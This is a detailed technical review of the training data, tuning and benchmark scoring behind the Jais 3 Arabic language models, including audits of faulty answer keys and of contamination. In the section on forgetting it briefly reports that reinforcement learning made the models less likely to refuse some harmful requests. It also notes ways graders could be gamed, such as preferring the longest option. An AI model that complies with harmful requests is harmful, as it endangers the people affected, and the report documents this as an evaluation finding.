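In the training log of the smallest model, the loss (the average of −log *p* for the correct next token) fell from 2.81 to 1.54 during the main stage. This means the probability the model gave the correct token rose from about 6% (*e*^−2.81) to about 21%. More than four fifths of the improvement came in the first 500 of 11,141 updates. The model probably adjusted first to the general character of the new text and then learned the finer points slowly.

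The main stage for the 375B model took 76,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 processors, compared with 5 million on the older A100 for ALLaM. The comparison understates the computing behind Jais 3 because it excludes the base model's earlier training by K2 Horizon's developers on 15 trillion tokens. But the lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who can download that base model. The complete adaptation, including the later stages, raised average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model.

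### Where 201.5 billion tokens came from

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic web pages, 2013–2024 | 28.4 | 14.1% |
| Arabic literature, poetry, news and religious scholarship | 9.7 | 4.8% |
| Arabic books supplied by partners | 11.9 | 5.9% |
| Translations of K2 Horizon's reasoning and question-answering data | 30.9 | 15.3% |
| English conversations paired with dialect translations | 26.9 | 13.4% |
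| English web text turned into Arabizi | 25.1 | 12.5% |
| Machine rewrites of Arabic pages, and pages with added questions | 5.9 | 2.9% |
| Arabic chat examples | 5.5 | 2.7% |
| Small sets for diacritics, web search and school exams | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| English finance and economics | 6.3 | 3.1% |
| Replay of K2 Horizon's own training data | 50.4 | 25.0% |

*Jais 3* counts the first two rows, 19% of the mixture, as natural Arabic. People presumably wrote the partners' books as well, so the share of human-written Arabic is probably closer to 25%. Translated and synthetic sources make up 44%, including the English half of the paired conversations (about 6% of the total). If the replayed text is nearly all English, about two thirds of the mixture is Arabic in one script or the other.

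The developers used so much artificial text because they had run out of natural text. They searched 83 snapshots of the public web, and only 28.4 billion tokens of Arabic remained after they removed duplicates and junk. One of the English web collections in the Jais 2 trials, drawn from the same kind of snapshots, has tens of trillions. The older Arabic pages were also the worst, with filters removing 25–44% of documents from the 2014–2017 snapshots, compared with about 14% from those of 2023–2024. Repeating the good pages would also have supplied enough text, but a model learns less from each repetition, and the developers chose to use every Arabic source once.

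This shortage is hard to reconcile with the 624 billion Arabic tokens used to train Jais 2. Different tokenizers can explain only a small part of the gap. The Jais 2 team reused the Arabic collection from the first Jais, which included machine-translated text, and applied looser filters to it. *Jais 2* doesn't say how much of the total was translated or duplicated. The 624 billion figure is therefore best read as the amount of Arabic text used in training, and it may overstate how much Arabic people have written online.

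### What translated and generated text can introduce

Al-Khalifa and colleagues warn that translated text can carry Western cultural bias into a model. They still think developers could not have built Arabic models with billions of parameters without translated text, and they cite ALLaM's finding that models trained without translations tend to have a higher training loss. That finding is limited support, because machine translations are often more regular than human writing, so a model can predict them more easily without knowing Arabic any better.

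The dialect data for Jais 3 show how the bias could arise. GLM-5, a Chinese model, translated English conversations into the dialects, and Jais 2 wrote a second version of each. A language model then scored both for dialect, meaning and naturalness. A good translation teaches the model how Egyptians phrase things, but the conversations are still about subjects that English speakers chose.

Translation also causes mechanical errors. In a pilot run, the translating model often truncated long mathematical derivations, so the Jais 3 developers reduced mathematics from 31% to about 14% of the text they planned to translate. In another set, each request came with an automatic check, such as whether the answer contains a certain keyword. After translation into Arabic, some checks still looked for the English word and would have marked correct answers as wrong. The developers repaired or removed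 these. Human raters gave the translated reasoning data 4.95 out of 5, but they saw only 50 short samples, which would not have revealed a problem with long texts.

Generated text can be false. One English set in the cooldown consists of machine-written lessons with questions and answers on 47 subjects. A check of the answers with a larger model gave an estimated error rate of 18.6% overall and about 75% in research-level algebra and physics. The developers corrected or deleted more than 46,000 answers and estimate that at least 9% of the rest are still wrong. The set makes up only 4% of the cooldown, so the damage is probably limited.

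### Filters that throw away good Arabic

Web text contains menus, advertisements and spam, which developers remove with simple rules. A rule may reject a page if its words are too short on average, if it repeats itself, or if too few of its characters are letters. Typical thresholds come from English. Written Arabic words are short, partly because they leave out most vowels, and *Jais 3* reports that a minimum average word length of 3.5 characters rejected 19.7% of a sample of classical and religious Arabic prose. Lowering the minimum to 3.2 reduced rejections to zero. Lowering the required share of letters from 80% to 65% reduced rejections from 54.4% to 9.6%.

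Some rules failed for reasons that only became clear when the developers read the rejected pages:

- One rule required common words such as "from" and "in", but its list had no diacritics. It did not recognise the same words in fully marked text and rejected 56% of a collection of hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds).
- Another rule removed pages written mostly in capitals. Arabic has no capitals, so in a paragraph that mentioned CNN or OPEC, all the letters that could be capitals were. The rule removed 22.4% of one news source.
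- A list of offensive words matched parts of innocent ones, such as *zabūn*, "customer". Correcting it brought back 76.4% of the dialect documents that it had removed.

Even a set of rules adjusted for Arabic did not suit every kind of Arabic text. The developers eventually gave each source its own settings:

| Source | Removed by the shared rules | Removed by adjusted rules | Main reason for the difference |
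|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | 100% | 4.6% | No Arabic letters |
| Records of a model searching Wikipedia | 66.3% | 0.4% | English reasoning |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 38% | Filter not used | Category lists, foreign titles |
| Text with full diacritics | 33.8% | 0.3% | Long passages without full stops |
| Literature | 21.3% | 4.3% | Very long texts, diacritics |
| Dialect translations | 12% | 0.8% | Legitimate repetition |

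The standard tool for finding near-duplicates also failed on Wikipedia. It groups articles with similar wording and keeps one from each group. One group contained 12,706 short articles about Moroccan villages, which follow the same template but describe different places. The tool would have deleted 63,485 articles in all, but a closer comparison found that only six of them were real duplicates.

These checks show that the rejected text was mostly valid, but the developers did not train a model on each version to measure how much keeping it helped. The benefit is probably largest for Arabizi and fully marked text, since the shared rules would have removed all of the Arabizi and a third of the fully marked text.

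### Instruction data

The Jais 2 developers trained the model on more than 20 million requests with answers, going through the full set three times. They produced many of these by putting existing data into templates. For example, a sentence in Egyptian Arabic with its English translation becomes a request to translate into English and another to translate into Egyptian Arabic, each in several wordings. According to *Jais 2*, the model's ability to follow complicated instructions eventually stopped improving, even as the developers added more such examples.

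Instruction tuning for Jais 3 used 22.2 million examples. Two competing multilingual models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen, wrote and checked much of the new Arabic material. In one set of 1.38 million questions about the 22 members of the Arab League, Gemma wrote both the questions and the answers, about 70% of them in the dialect of the relevant country. Gemma and Qwen then checked the facts, and the developers removed any answer that both models marked wrong. The developers had about 220,000 of the examples checked against outside sources, mainly Arabic Wikipedia. In the rest, an error shared by both models could easily get through.

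Native speakers contributed smaller sets aimed at particular weaknesses. They found that an earlier Jais model usually understood misspelled questions unless the error produced another real word. For example, changing one letter turns *al-ṣiyām* ("fasting") into *al-ṣayyād* ("the hunter"). When asked about the physical benefits of "the hunter", the model described the benefits of hunting. The speakers wrote 893 questions with misspellings or false premises, and Gemma generated variations of them.

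Some of the training material also resembles the tests. The developers prepared about 103,000 synthetic questions in the style of ArabicMMLU, a widely used collection of Arabic school and university exam questions, and put similar multiple-choice questions into the cooldown. They removed training examples that matched test questions, but they searched by wording, which would miss paraphrases and translations. Part of Jais 3's advantage on exam-style tests may therefore come from practice with the format. In the cooldown sets, the correct answer is the longest in 38–57% of questions, against about 25% by chance, so a model could learn to prefer long answers. The developers noticed this pattern and left it in.

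### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

For preference tuning, the Jais 2 developers used direct preference optimization (DPO). Given a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, training lowers

−log σ( β [ log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)) ] )

π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The quantity falls when *a* becomes more likely, relative to its starting point, than *b* does.

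The Jais 3 developers used a related method for a narrower purpose. After instruction tuning, their models sometimes repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit. The developers let each model generate text, found the token where a repetition began, and trained the model to prefer other plausible tokens from its own predictions at that point. *Jais 3* reports that, on a test designed to provoke repetition, the average repetition rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2%, and the smallest model's rate fell from 31.1% to 1.2%.

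Reinforcement learning came last, with 19,769 prompts. Besides mathematics and code, the tasks were:

- following precise Arabic instructions, such as using an exact number of a certain letter;
- adding diacritics to a text;
- grammatical analysis (*iʿrāb*), in which the model states the role and case of each word.

For each prompt the model generated 16 answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If four of the 16 solve a mathematics problem, for example, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

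Arabic tasks needed finer grading than right or wrong. For diacritics, the program combined the share of correct letters, the share of fully correct words and the accuracy on word endings. Endings were scored separately because they carry much of the grammar but are too few to affect the share of correct letters much. An answer that changed any of the original letters scored zero.

This stage raised scores for diacritics and grammatical analysis by 5 to 9 points, depending on the model, and for instruction following by 7 points on average. The largest model's score rose from 83.7% to about 94% on the developers' own test of Arabic instructions. The training used the same grading programs as that test, though with different prompts, so the result shows that the model learned these types of instruction but is weaker evidence that it follows Arabic instructions better in general.

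### Replay, and what the models still forgot

To limit forgetting, the Jais 3 developers replayed text from K2 Horizon's training, including English web pages, written-out reasoning, and records of a model using tools. This text made up a quarter of the tokens in continual pretraining, cooldown and instruction tuning. The developers tried replay shares of 10%, 25% and 50%, and found that 25% best balanced learning Arabic with keeping old abilities. They don't give the scores behind this choice.

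Replay can also help the new language. *Jais 3* cites a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which leaving out English harmed later performance in the target language, even though the model predicted text in that language about equally well either way. A developer who watches only the Arabic training loss could miss this damage.

To see what Jais 3 had lost, its developers compared it with K2 Horizon on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to complete tasks with many steps. Of 38 comparisons for the models up to 36B, 21 scores rose, nine stayed about the same and eight fell. The 3.7B model lost 11 points on MCPMark, a test of tool use, while the 7B to 36B models improved on it. On WildClawBench, a set of long, open-ended English tasks, the 32B model lost 5.9 points and the 36B model lost 10.7. The adaptation data contained few tasks like these. WildClawBench has only 29 tasks, and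 10.7 points is equal to about three of them.

Some of the losses shrank after reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, the 3.7B and 7B models were 8.0 and 9.5 points below K2 Horizon before this training and 1.6 points below afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, especially if developers teach one skill at a time. The developers trained the 3.7B model on the five skills either in sequence or mixed together. The sequence began with instruction following, and within 120 updates the model lost about 13 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic in English. The later mathematics stage recovered less than two of those points. The mixed version kept its score, so the developers used that method for all six models. Both versions became less likely to refuse some harmful requests. The developers ran each version only once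 and tried only one order of skills.

It is less clear how much general English knowledge the model lost during adaptation. *Jais 3* compares the model's English scores with those of other developers' models, but not with K2 Horizon's. The agentic tests are mostly in English and would reveal a severe loss, but a model could forget many facts and still do well on them.

The largest model, the 375B K2 Horizon, improved on none of the seven agentic test scores that the developers could compare, and four of them fell by 1.5 to 6.2 points. One of the four was for office work with Arabic files, a kind of task the developers had added special training for. The model solved 69.1% of those tasks before the training and 64.1% after it. MiniMax-M3, whose recorded work served as the training examples, solved 49.5%, and the developers think the largest model had little to gain from imitating a weaker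 one. The smaller models all started below MiniMax-M3 and improved by 15.5 to 38.2 points.

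## How Arabic ability is scored, and where the scoring goes wrong

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A program puts each question into a standard prompt, runs the model, compares the output with the known answer and averages the results. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model's Arabic look worse than it is. Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) describes a program that checked the wording of the answer options instead of their position in the list. The error changed the scores of some weak models by up to 20 points and hardly affected strong ones. The first version of Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) left the reading passages out of some prompts, so models had to answer questions about texts they never received.

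### Option probabilities and written answers

The cheapest way to score a multiple-choice question does not require the model to write anything. The program feeds in the question *q* and computes how probable the model finds each option *cᵢ* as the next piece of text:

*ℓᵢ* = log *P*(*cᵢ* | *q*)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower, and programs often adjust for length. For example, an option of four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about 0.06. It ranks below a one-token option at 0.3, but above it if the program averages per token.

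This method is fast and repeatable, and it works on pretrained models that cannot yet follow instructions. According to *Jais 3*, most Arabic leaderboards use it. It works poorly for reasoning models, because the program measures the probability of each option directly after the question, where such a model would normally start reasoning. All the options are then improbable, and the differences between their probabilities are a poor guide to the answer the model would have given after reasoning.

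Some low scores on QIMMA, a leaderboard run by the Technology Innovation Institute, are hard to explain except by the scoring method. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) scored most of its multiple-choice tests by the probability a model gave each answer option. On one set of science questions, the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B got 85.0%, while the finished version, which can reason, got 24.5%, about what guessing would give. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have removed that much scientific knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 27.6% on Arabic school exams, yet it scored higher than Jais 2 70B at explaining Arabic poems in writing. AlQadi and colleagues attribute the low scores of the smaller gpt-oss-20b to limited Arabic, but the scoring method seems the more likely cause. The method can also fail for ordinary chat models. A 235B version of Qwen3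 without a reasoning mode got 37.2% on the same exams, although the QIMMA team relied on what appears to be the same model to check the exam questions for errors.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and then find the answer in its text. Zbib and colleagues asked for a single letter and compared it with the key. This works if the model replies with only the letter, but a model that explains its answer first, or writes out the option in words, may lose a point for a correct answer. The *Jais 3* developers therefore gave most answers to an automatic judge, a second language model that is given the key and checks whether the answer matches it, wherever in the text the answer appears. The judge reads only the last 32,768 characters of a very long answer. If a model reasons but never gives a final answer, the judge grades the last 2,000 characters of its reasoning.

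Open-ended questions need a judge even more. Older methods count the words that an answer shares with the reference, or compare numerical representations of the two texts, as BERTScore does. *BALSAM* (2025), which presents a platform with 78 Arabic tasks, found that automatic judges agreed closely with human ratings and that these older measures did not. QIMMA still uses BERTScore for its legal, medical and poetry answers. On its 79 questions about Saudi law, Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 68.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 54.9. Gemma 3 may have scored higher because its answers were closer to the references in length and style, and probably not because it knows Saudi law better.

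Automatic judges have their own weaknesses. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.82 to 0.98 between *BALSAM*'s judge and human raters, but found that the automatic judges in most other Arabic tests had never been checked against people. It also warns that results can be circular when the judge resembles the model it grades. Gemma 4, for example, grades the translation tests in the Jais 3 suite, is itself scored on them, and generated part of Jais 3's training data.

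A few abilities can be tested without a judge. AraIFBench, the Jais 3 developers' test of following instructions in Arabic, has 1,000 tasks based on real user requests. In one, the model must answer whether artificial intelligence will endanger people, using exactly 12 words and exactly three Arabic commas. A program counts both, and the model passes only if both counts are right. The score doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so a useless one with the right counts would pass.

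Free answers also vary from run to run, because models usually pick each token partly at random. When the Jais 3 developers repeated their tests on one model size with different random seeds, the standard deviation was below one point in 53 of 86 combinations of test and reasoning setting. On small or difficult tests it was two points or more, so a one-point lead in a single run is often too small to show that one model is better.

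### Native, translated and synthetic questions

Test makers can collect questions written in Arabic, translate an English test or have a language model write new questions. Translation takes little work and lets researchers compare a model's scores across languages, but it can change the correct answer. Arabic GSM8K, a translation of the school arithmetic test GSM8K, asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The listed answer is 130, five times the 26 letters of the English alphabet. The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so an Arabic reader would answer 140.

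A translation can also be correct but awkward. AlQadi and colleagues reviewed the Arabic versions of two programming tests and reworded 145 of 164 problems in one and 308 of 378 in the other. Some of the original wording did not make clear whether a range of numbers included its endpoints. A model able to write the program could still fail because it misread the instructions.

Language models can write questions directly in Arabic, which avoids translation but raises the problem of circularity again. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote multiple-choice questions for a test of Saudi law, and a Qwen model wrote part of the science test on which Qwen3-8B did well before tuning. A model may do better on questions written by a related model, since those questions are likely to cover facts that both have learned.

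Native questions avoid these problems, but good ones take a lot of work. For their grammar test, Zbib and colleagues had linguists write new questions, ordinary native speakers reject those that were too easy or unclear, and a senior linguist check the rest. Even so, the correct answer is option A in 34% of the 150 questions and D in only 12.7%, so a model that always chose A would beat random guessing. For two newer grammar tests, the *Jais 3* developers balanced the positions of the correct answers almost exactly. Two experts reviewed each of 1,500 candidate questions per test, after which 1,446 remained in one test and 1,344 in the other.

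Native tests are not necessarily more accurate than translated ones. The Jais 3 audit described below removed 1.0% of the items in Arabic GSM8K and 5.3% of those in ArabicMMLU, whose questions come from real Arab school exams. The comparison is a little unfair, because the audit checked only items that some strong model had failed, and strong models fail few of GSM8K's arithmetic problems. But exam papers contain mistakes, people make more when they copy the papers into a dataset, and some facts change. The answer key for one ArabicMMLU question gives the number of NATO members as 15, but the alliance now has 32.

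### ArabicMMLU, the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard and AraGen

ArabicMMLU (2024) is the test that developers of Arabic models cite most. Fajri Koto and colleagues, mostly at MBZUAI, collected about 14,500 multiple-choice questions in MSA from exams in eight Arab countries. The questions cover 40 subjects from primary school to university, including physics, history, Islamic studies, Arabic grammar and the driving test. The team knew that some answer keys were wrong and estimated that even a perfect model would score only about 96%. A score of 80% shows broad school knowledge in MSA but is weak evidence of how well the model writes or handles dialect.

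A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same tests. Arabic leaderboards often used to ask developers to run the tests themselves and send in the scores, which nobody could check. In May 2024 the Arabic AI group 2A2I, the Technology Innovation Institute and the model-sharing site Hugging Face launched the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which ran the models centrally on 14 benchmarks. Within months, more than 180 organisations had submitted over 700 models.

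Many of the 14 benchmarks were direct translations from English. On others, including one about Arab cultural values, models of various sizes had come close to perfect scores, so the results no longer separated them. Version 2 followed in February 2025. According to Hugging Face, it dropped the machine-translated and saturated tests and added:

- ArabicMMLU, and a human translation of the English test that inspired it;
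- MadinahQA, on Arabic language and grammar;
- AraTrust, 522 questions on safety and truthfulness;
- ALRAGE, in which a model answers questions using passages from 40 Arabic books.

Version 2 is thus more Arabic than version 1 but not fully native. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked first in it, ahead of a Qwen-based model that had done better in version 1. The new tests were probably one reason for the change, though only about 80 models had been tested on version 2 by then. ALRAGE has both kinds of circularity, because Llama 3.1 wrote its questions, which native speakers then checked, and a Qwen model grades the answers. It is one of several tests, so this probably explains little of Llama's lead.

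Inception and MBZUAI introduced the AraGen leaderboard in December 2024 with 279 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, spelling and safety, some in multi-turn conversations, according to Middle East AI News' *Hugging Face, Inception & MBZUAI launch new Arabic LLM leaderboard*. Models write their own answers, and an automatic judge rates each one for correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The organisers keep the questions secret for three months, then publish and replace them, as Inception's *Rethinking LLM Evaluation with 3C3H* (2024) explains. In March 2025 they added a separate leaderboard for instruction following, announced in Inception's *Redefining Arabic Ai Evaluation* (2025).

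Hugging Face compared the ranks of five models on version 2, AraGen and a private leaderboard based on human preferences. Llama 3.3 came first on the two public leaderboards and third on the private one. This similarity is mildly reassuring, but five models are too few to show that the leaderboards measure the same thing.

Model makers run most of these tests. The headline results in *Jais 2* come from AraGen, which the Jais developers run, and from version 2 of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, pays for the hardware behind that leaderboard and runs QIMMA. There is no sign that either group has rigged a ranking, and Jais 2 70B, a rival to Falcon, led the main comparison in the QIMMA paper. But developers tend to write tests for the abilities they have worked on, which can favour their own models even without dishonesty.

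### What more than 40 benchmarks leave out

Alzubaidi and colleagues, who also work at the Technology Innovation Institute, reviewed more than 40 Arabic benchmarks published up to early 2025. They sorted them into knowledge, language tasks, culture and dialects, and tests of particular properties such as safety. Part of their summary reads:

| Area | Datasets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| School and science exams | 8 | Few applied tasks |
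| Culture and dialects | 7 | Uneven coverage of dialects |
| Reading comprehension | 5 | Differing methods |
| Made-up facts | 3 | No standard test |
| Poetry and literature | 3 | Few genres |
| Law | 2 | Few legal systems |

Exams dominate partly because they already exist and come with answers. The survey found few or no tests of long conversations, facts that change over time, sarcasm, Arabic mixed with English or French, or dialects such as Sudanese and Mauritanian. Many Arabic speakers write in these ways every day. Later work has filled some of the gaps. For example, the Jais 3 suite includes multi-turn conversations.

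The surveyed tests also differ in ways that make scores hard to compare. Some label answer options with Latin letters and others with Arabic letters, and models may have had more exposure to Latin ones. Some prompts include up to five solved examples and others include none. About a quarter of the benchmarks were at least partly private, so outsiders could not repeat the results.

Test sizes range from a few hundred items to more than two million. On a test of 150 questions, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone. On the much larger ArabicMMLU, the margin is about 0.7 points. Many leaderboards give small and large tests equal weight in their averages, so a few lucky answers on a small test can count as much as hundreds on a large one.

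### Two audits in 2026

In April 2026, AlQadi and colleagues checked 14 datasets before putting them on QIMMA. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every question-and-answer item on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as readable text, a clear question and a correct answer key. If either model gave an item fewer than seven points, or the two disagreed strongly, native speakers decided whether to keep it. They discarded 588 of about 52,000 items, or 1.1%.

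The faults were often crude. Some questions had no answer key, or a key that gave a nonexistent option. Others consisted of garbled characters or referred to a missing table. In a few ArabicMMLU subjects the reviewers discarded more than 80% of the questions, probably because someone had processed the original exam papers badly. They also discarded questions about Arab culture whose "correct" answer was a stereotype about a whole nation or gender.

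The seven-point threshold probably let through many questions with wrong answer keys. A well-written question with a wrong key fails the criterion on the answer and perhaps the one on factual accuracy, but it can still score eight out of ten. A person would have looked at it only if the two models disagreed strongly about it.

The *Jais 3* developers, who published their audit in October, used a stricter procedure:

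1. They ran the strongest competing models on each test and collected every item that at least one of them got wrong.
2. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reviewed these items separately, with the question, options and key in view. Each model named any fault it found and rated it as minor or as serious enough to prevent reliable scoring.
3. The developers removed an item only if all three models found a serious fault, though the models did not have to agree on what it was.

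They removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. For about half of these, at least two of the three models flagged the answer key as wrong. Another 12% had several correct options, 9% had none, and 7% lacked a passage or other context needed to answer them. English tests have similar problems, and *Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in the original MMLU contain errors.

On the tests that both teams examined, the Jais 3 developers removed far more:

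| Test | Discarded for QIMMA | Removed by the Jais 3 developers |
|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 436 of 14,163 (3.1%) | 765 of 14,455 (5.3%) |
| ArabCulture | 7 of 3,482 (0.2%) | 73 of 3,482 (2.1%) |
| Fann or Flop (poetry) | 43 of 6,984 (0.6%) | 230 of 6,984 (3.3%) |
| GAT (Saudi aptitude test) | 1 of 13,986 (under 0.1%) | 199 of 7,017 (2.8%), mathematics only |

The poetry figures are not fully comparable, because the Jais 3 developers used a multiple-choice version, whose answer options can also be faulty. The widest gap was on the medical exam test MedAraBench. QIMMA had kept 4,927 items, and the Jais 3 developers removed 896 from a set of exactly that size. Stronger reviewing models and the QIMMA threshold probably explain most of the difference, but the Jais 3 developers may also have removed some valid questions.

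### How far to trust the Jais 3 audit

Nobody reviewed the items that all the strong models "passed", so the audit could not find faults in them. *Jais 3* acknowledges this limitation. Models trained on much the same web text can share a mistake, and if the answer key contains that mistake too, they all pass the item and nobody reviews it. If every strong model had assumed a 26-letter alphabet, the arithmetic problem above would still be in the test. Reviewing a random sample of the passed items would show how common such cases are.

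Removing items that strong models fail also raises the scores of strong models. If *r* is the share of items removed, the change in a model's score is

gain = *r* × (accuracy on the kept items − accuracy on the removed items)

For ArabicMMLU, *r* is 0.053, so the published gains reveal how differently each model did on the two groups:

| Model | Gain on ArabicMMLU (points) | Accuracy on kept items minus removed items (points) |
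|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.25 | 80 |
| Jais 3 375B | 4.01 | 76 |
| Jais 3 7B | 3.89 | 74 |
| Jais 2 8B | 2.27 | 43 |
| Falcon-H1 1.5B | 1.17 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore matched the key on at most a fifth of the removed items, less than the quarter expected from random guessing among four options. This could have happened because the keys were wrong and the model kept choosing the right answer. It could also have happened because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three reviewers and tended to call a key wrong whenever it disagreed. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would have been better to use reviewers that were not also among the models being tested, or to have each reviewer answer the question before it saw the key.

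Requiring all three models to agree protects against one model's errors, but not against errors they share. For example, all three could wrongly flag a question as faulty because it involves an unfamiliar local custom or dialect word. Arabic-speaking annotators reviewed a random sample of the removed items for this reason, but *Jais 3* does not give a figure for how often they agreed with the models.

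SILMA.AI, a company that makes Arabic models, took a bigger risk by using two models to filter the questions for its own benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *ABBL*, the company started with hundreds of questions from 64 existing datasets and dropped the more than half that neither GPT-4.1 nor Gemini 2.5 could answer. People then checked and corrected the rest. Many of the dropped questions were probably broken, but this filter also removes any valid question too hard for both models, and hard questions are the most useful for comparing strong models.

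The Jais 3 audit seems to have done little harm to comparisons between models. Rankings stayed almost the same, and Jais 3 375B gained about as much on ArabicMMLU as other open models of similar size. The gap between large and small models did widen, by about two points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Jais 2 8B. Scores from before and after the audit are not comparable, so a developer who compares its audited score with a rival's older one gets an unearned advantage of up to four points on ArabicMMLU. Arabic speakers can check the removed questions in the Jais 3 release, except those from five tests with restricted or unclear licences, for which the release leaves out the questions themselves.

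### Test questions in the training data

A score means less if the model saw the questions during training, a problem researchers call contamination. It can happen unintentionally. Test makers publish their questions and answers online for others to use, people copy them into code repositories and forum posts, and web crawlers collect all of it for the next training set. Exam questions may have been on the web for years before anyone turned them into a benchmark.

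Developers usually check whether test items appear in the training text by searching it for word sequences from the tests. The *Jais 3* developers first removed diacritics and merged spelling variants so that small differences would not hide a match. Their program then looked for shared runs of eight tokens and extended each match as far as it went. It flagged a document if the overlap with a test item was large enough, giving more weight to rare wording.

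The settings matter more in Arabic than in English. Eight tokens cover about four Arabic words with the K2 Horizon tokenizer but fewer than two with cl100k, so almost any common phrase would match with cl100k. Shared quotations also cause false alarms. Of the 149 million records in the main pretraining data, 111,089 matched a test item, but 95,400 of those shared only common text such as Quranic verses. The developers removed the other 15,689.

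Such a search cannot find a translation, because an English question and its Arabic version share almost no tokens except numerals. The English GSM8K problems have been public since 2021, with full solutions. A model that has memorised the English solution to the alphabet problem would answer 130 in Arabic and be marked correct, while a model that counts the 28 Arabic letters would be marked wrong. The search also misses problems that have new names and numbers but the same solution method. The risk is greatest for translated tests, though tests written in Arabic could have the same problem if a model has trained on English translations of the exam questions. The Jais 3 search also covered only the data its developers prepared, including the replayed text, and not the rest of K2 Horizon's pretraining data.

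Keeping the questions secret is a better defence. *BALSAM* hides its test sets, and AraGen replaces its questions every three months. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors in the answer key, and both 2026 audits depended on access to the questions. AraGen's schedule is a reasonable compromise because anyone can inspect the old questions once they are replaced. It requires a steady supply of new questions, though, which is easier to maintain for AraGen's 279 than it would be for the 14,500 in ArabicMMLU.

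## Knowledge and factual reliability by model origin and size

Two sets of results seem to disagree about whether a model built for Arabic knows more about Arabic grammar, Arab countries and Islamic law than a multilingual model of the same size. On a Stanford leaderboard from December 2025, open models tuned for Arabic ranked below the multilingual ones. In the Jais 3 developers' comparison of October 2026, an Arabic-centric model led clearly at small sizes and roughly tied at large ones. Differences in the models' size, age and ability to reason before answering explain much of the disagreement.

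### Two Stanford leaderboards

For HELM Arabic, Stanford CRFM ran models on seven existing tests, including ArabicMMLU, other school exams, grammar questions and questions about a supplied passage. The prompts contained no solved examples and labelled the answer options with Arabic letters. The team switched reasoning off and left out models that cannot run without it.

Qwen3 235B was the best open model, with a mean score of 0.786, and three other open multilingual models made the top ten. The open models trained or tuned for Arabic did worse. Stanford CRFM says age may be the reason, since the newest family among them, AceGPT-v2, dated from October 2024. Size probably mattered too, since the open Arabic models of the time had at most 70 billion parameters. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models of equal size compare. These figures come from the first version of the leaderboard,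 which left out some reading passages. According to an erratum of June 2026, version 2.0.0 corrects this and slightly changes some scores.

LLM-X, a closed model from Arabic.AI, had the highest mean score and came first on six of the seven tests. Arabic.AI helped produce the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the scoring because every prompt and answer is public, but a partner may know before its competitors which tests will count.

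In May 2026 the same collaboration released a second leaderboard, for business uses. *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry) describes its six tasks: writing company news from a list of facts, three kinds of finance question, and questions on United Arab Emirates law with and without the relevant statute. Reasoning was again turned off. LLM-X led with 0.826, and the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, came third overall with 0.738. AceGPT, ALLaM and Jais models again scored lower, and Mai and colleagues again suggest that their age may be the reason.

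Mai and colleagues classify LLM-X as multilingual, but its maker has presumably tuned it for Arabic. If so, an Arabic model leads both leaderboards, and only the open Arabic models lag. The finance questions are a weak test of Arabic knowledge because they were machine-translated from English textbooks.

The law questions are more informative about factual reliability. The best score was 0.99 when the prompt included the statute and 0.495 when it did not. Even the strongest models could interpret Emirati law in Arabic when given the text but could not reliably recall it, so a legal assistant that answered without the text would be wrong about half the time or more.

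### The Jais 3 comparison

*Jais 3*, written by the model's developers, sorts models into five size groups and tests them on the audited benchmarks and some new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of these tests. Three are audited and cover school and university subjects (ArabicMMLU), Islamic inheritance, and everyday culture in 13 Arab countries (ArabCulture). The fourth is a new test of grammar and vowelling. Models with a reasoning mode were run with it set to high effort. The Falcon-H1 models are the general ones, not the Arabic versions.

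| Group | Model | ArabicMMLU | Inheritance | Culture | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Jais 3 0.9B | 70.4 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| | Qwen3.5 2B | 63.1 | 26.1 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| | Falcon-H1 1.5B | 48.7 | 32.1 | 61.7 | 33.3 |
| 4B | Jais 3 3.7B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 92.1 |
| | Qwen3.5 4B | 75.2 | 50.7 | 76.2 | 72.7 |
| | Gemma 4 E2B | 69.4 | 51.6 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| 7B | Jais 3 7B | 85.2 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 93.2 |
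| | Gemma 4 12B | 84.1 | 74.5 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 80.9 | 61.1 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
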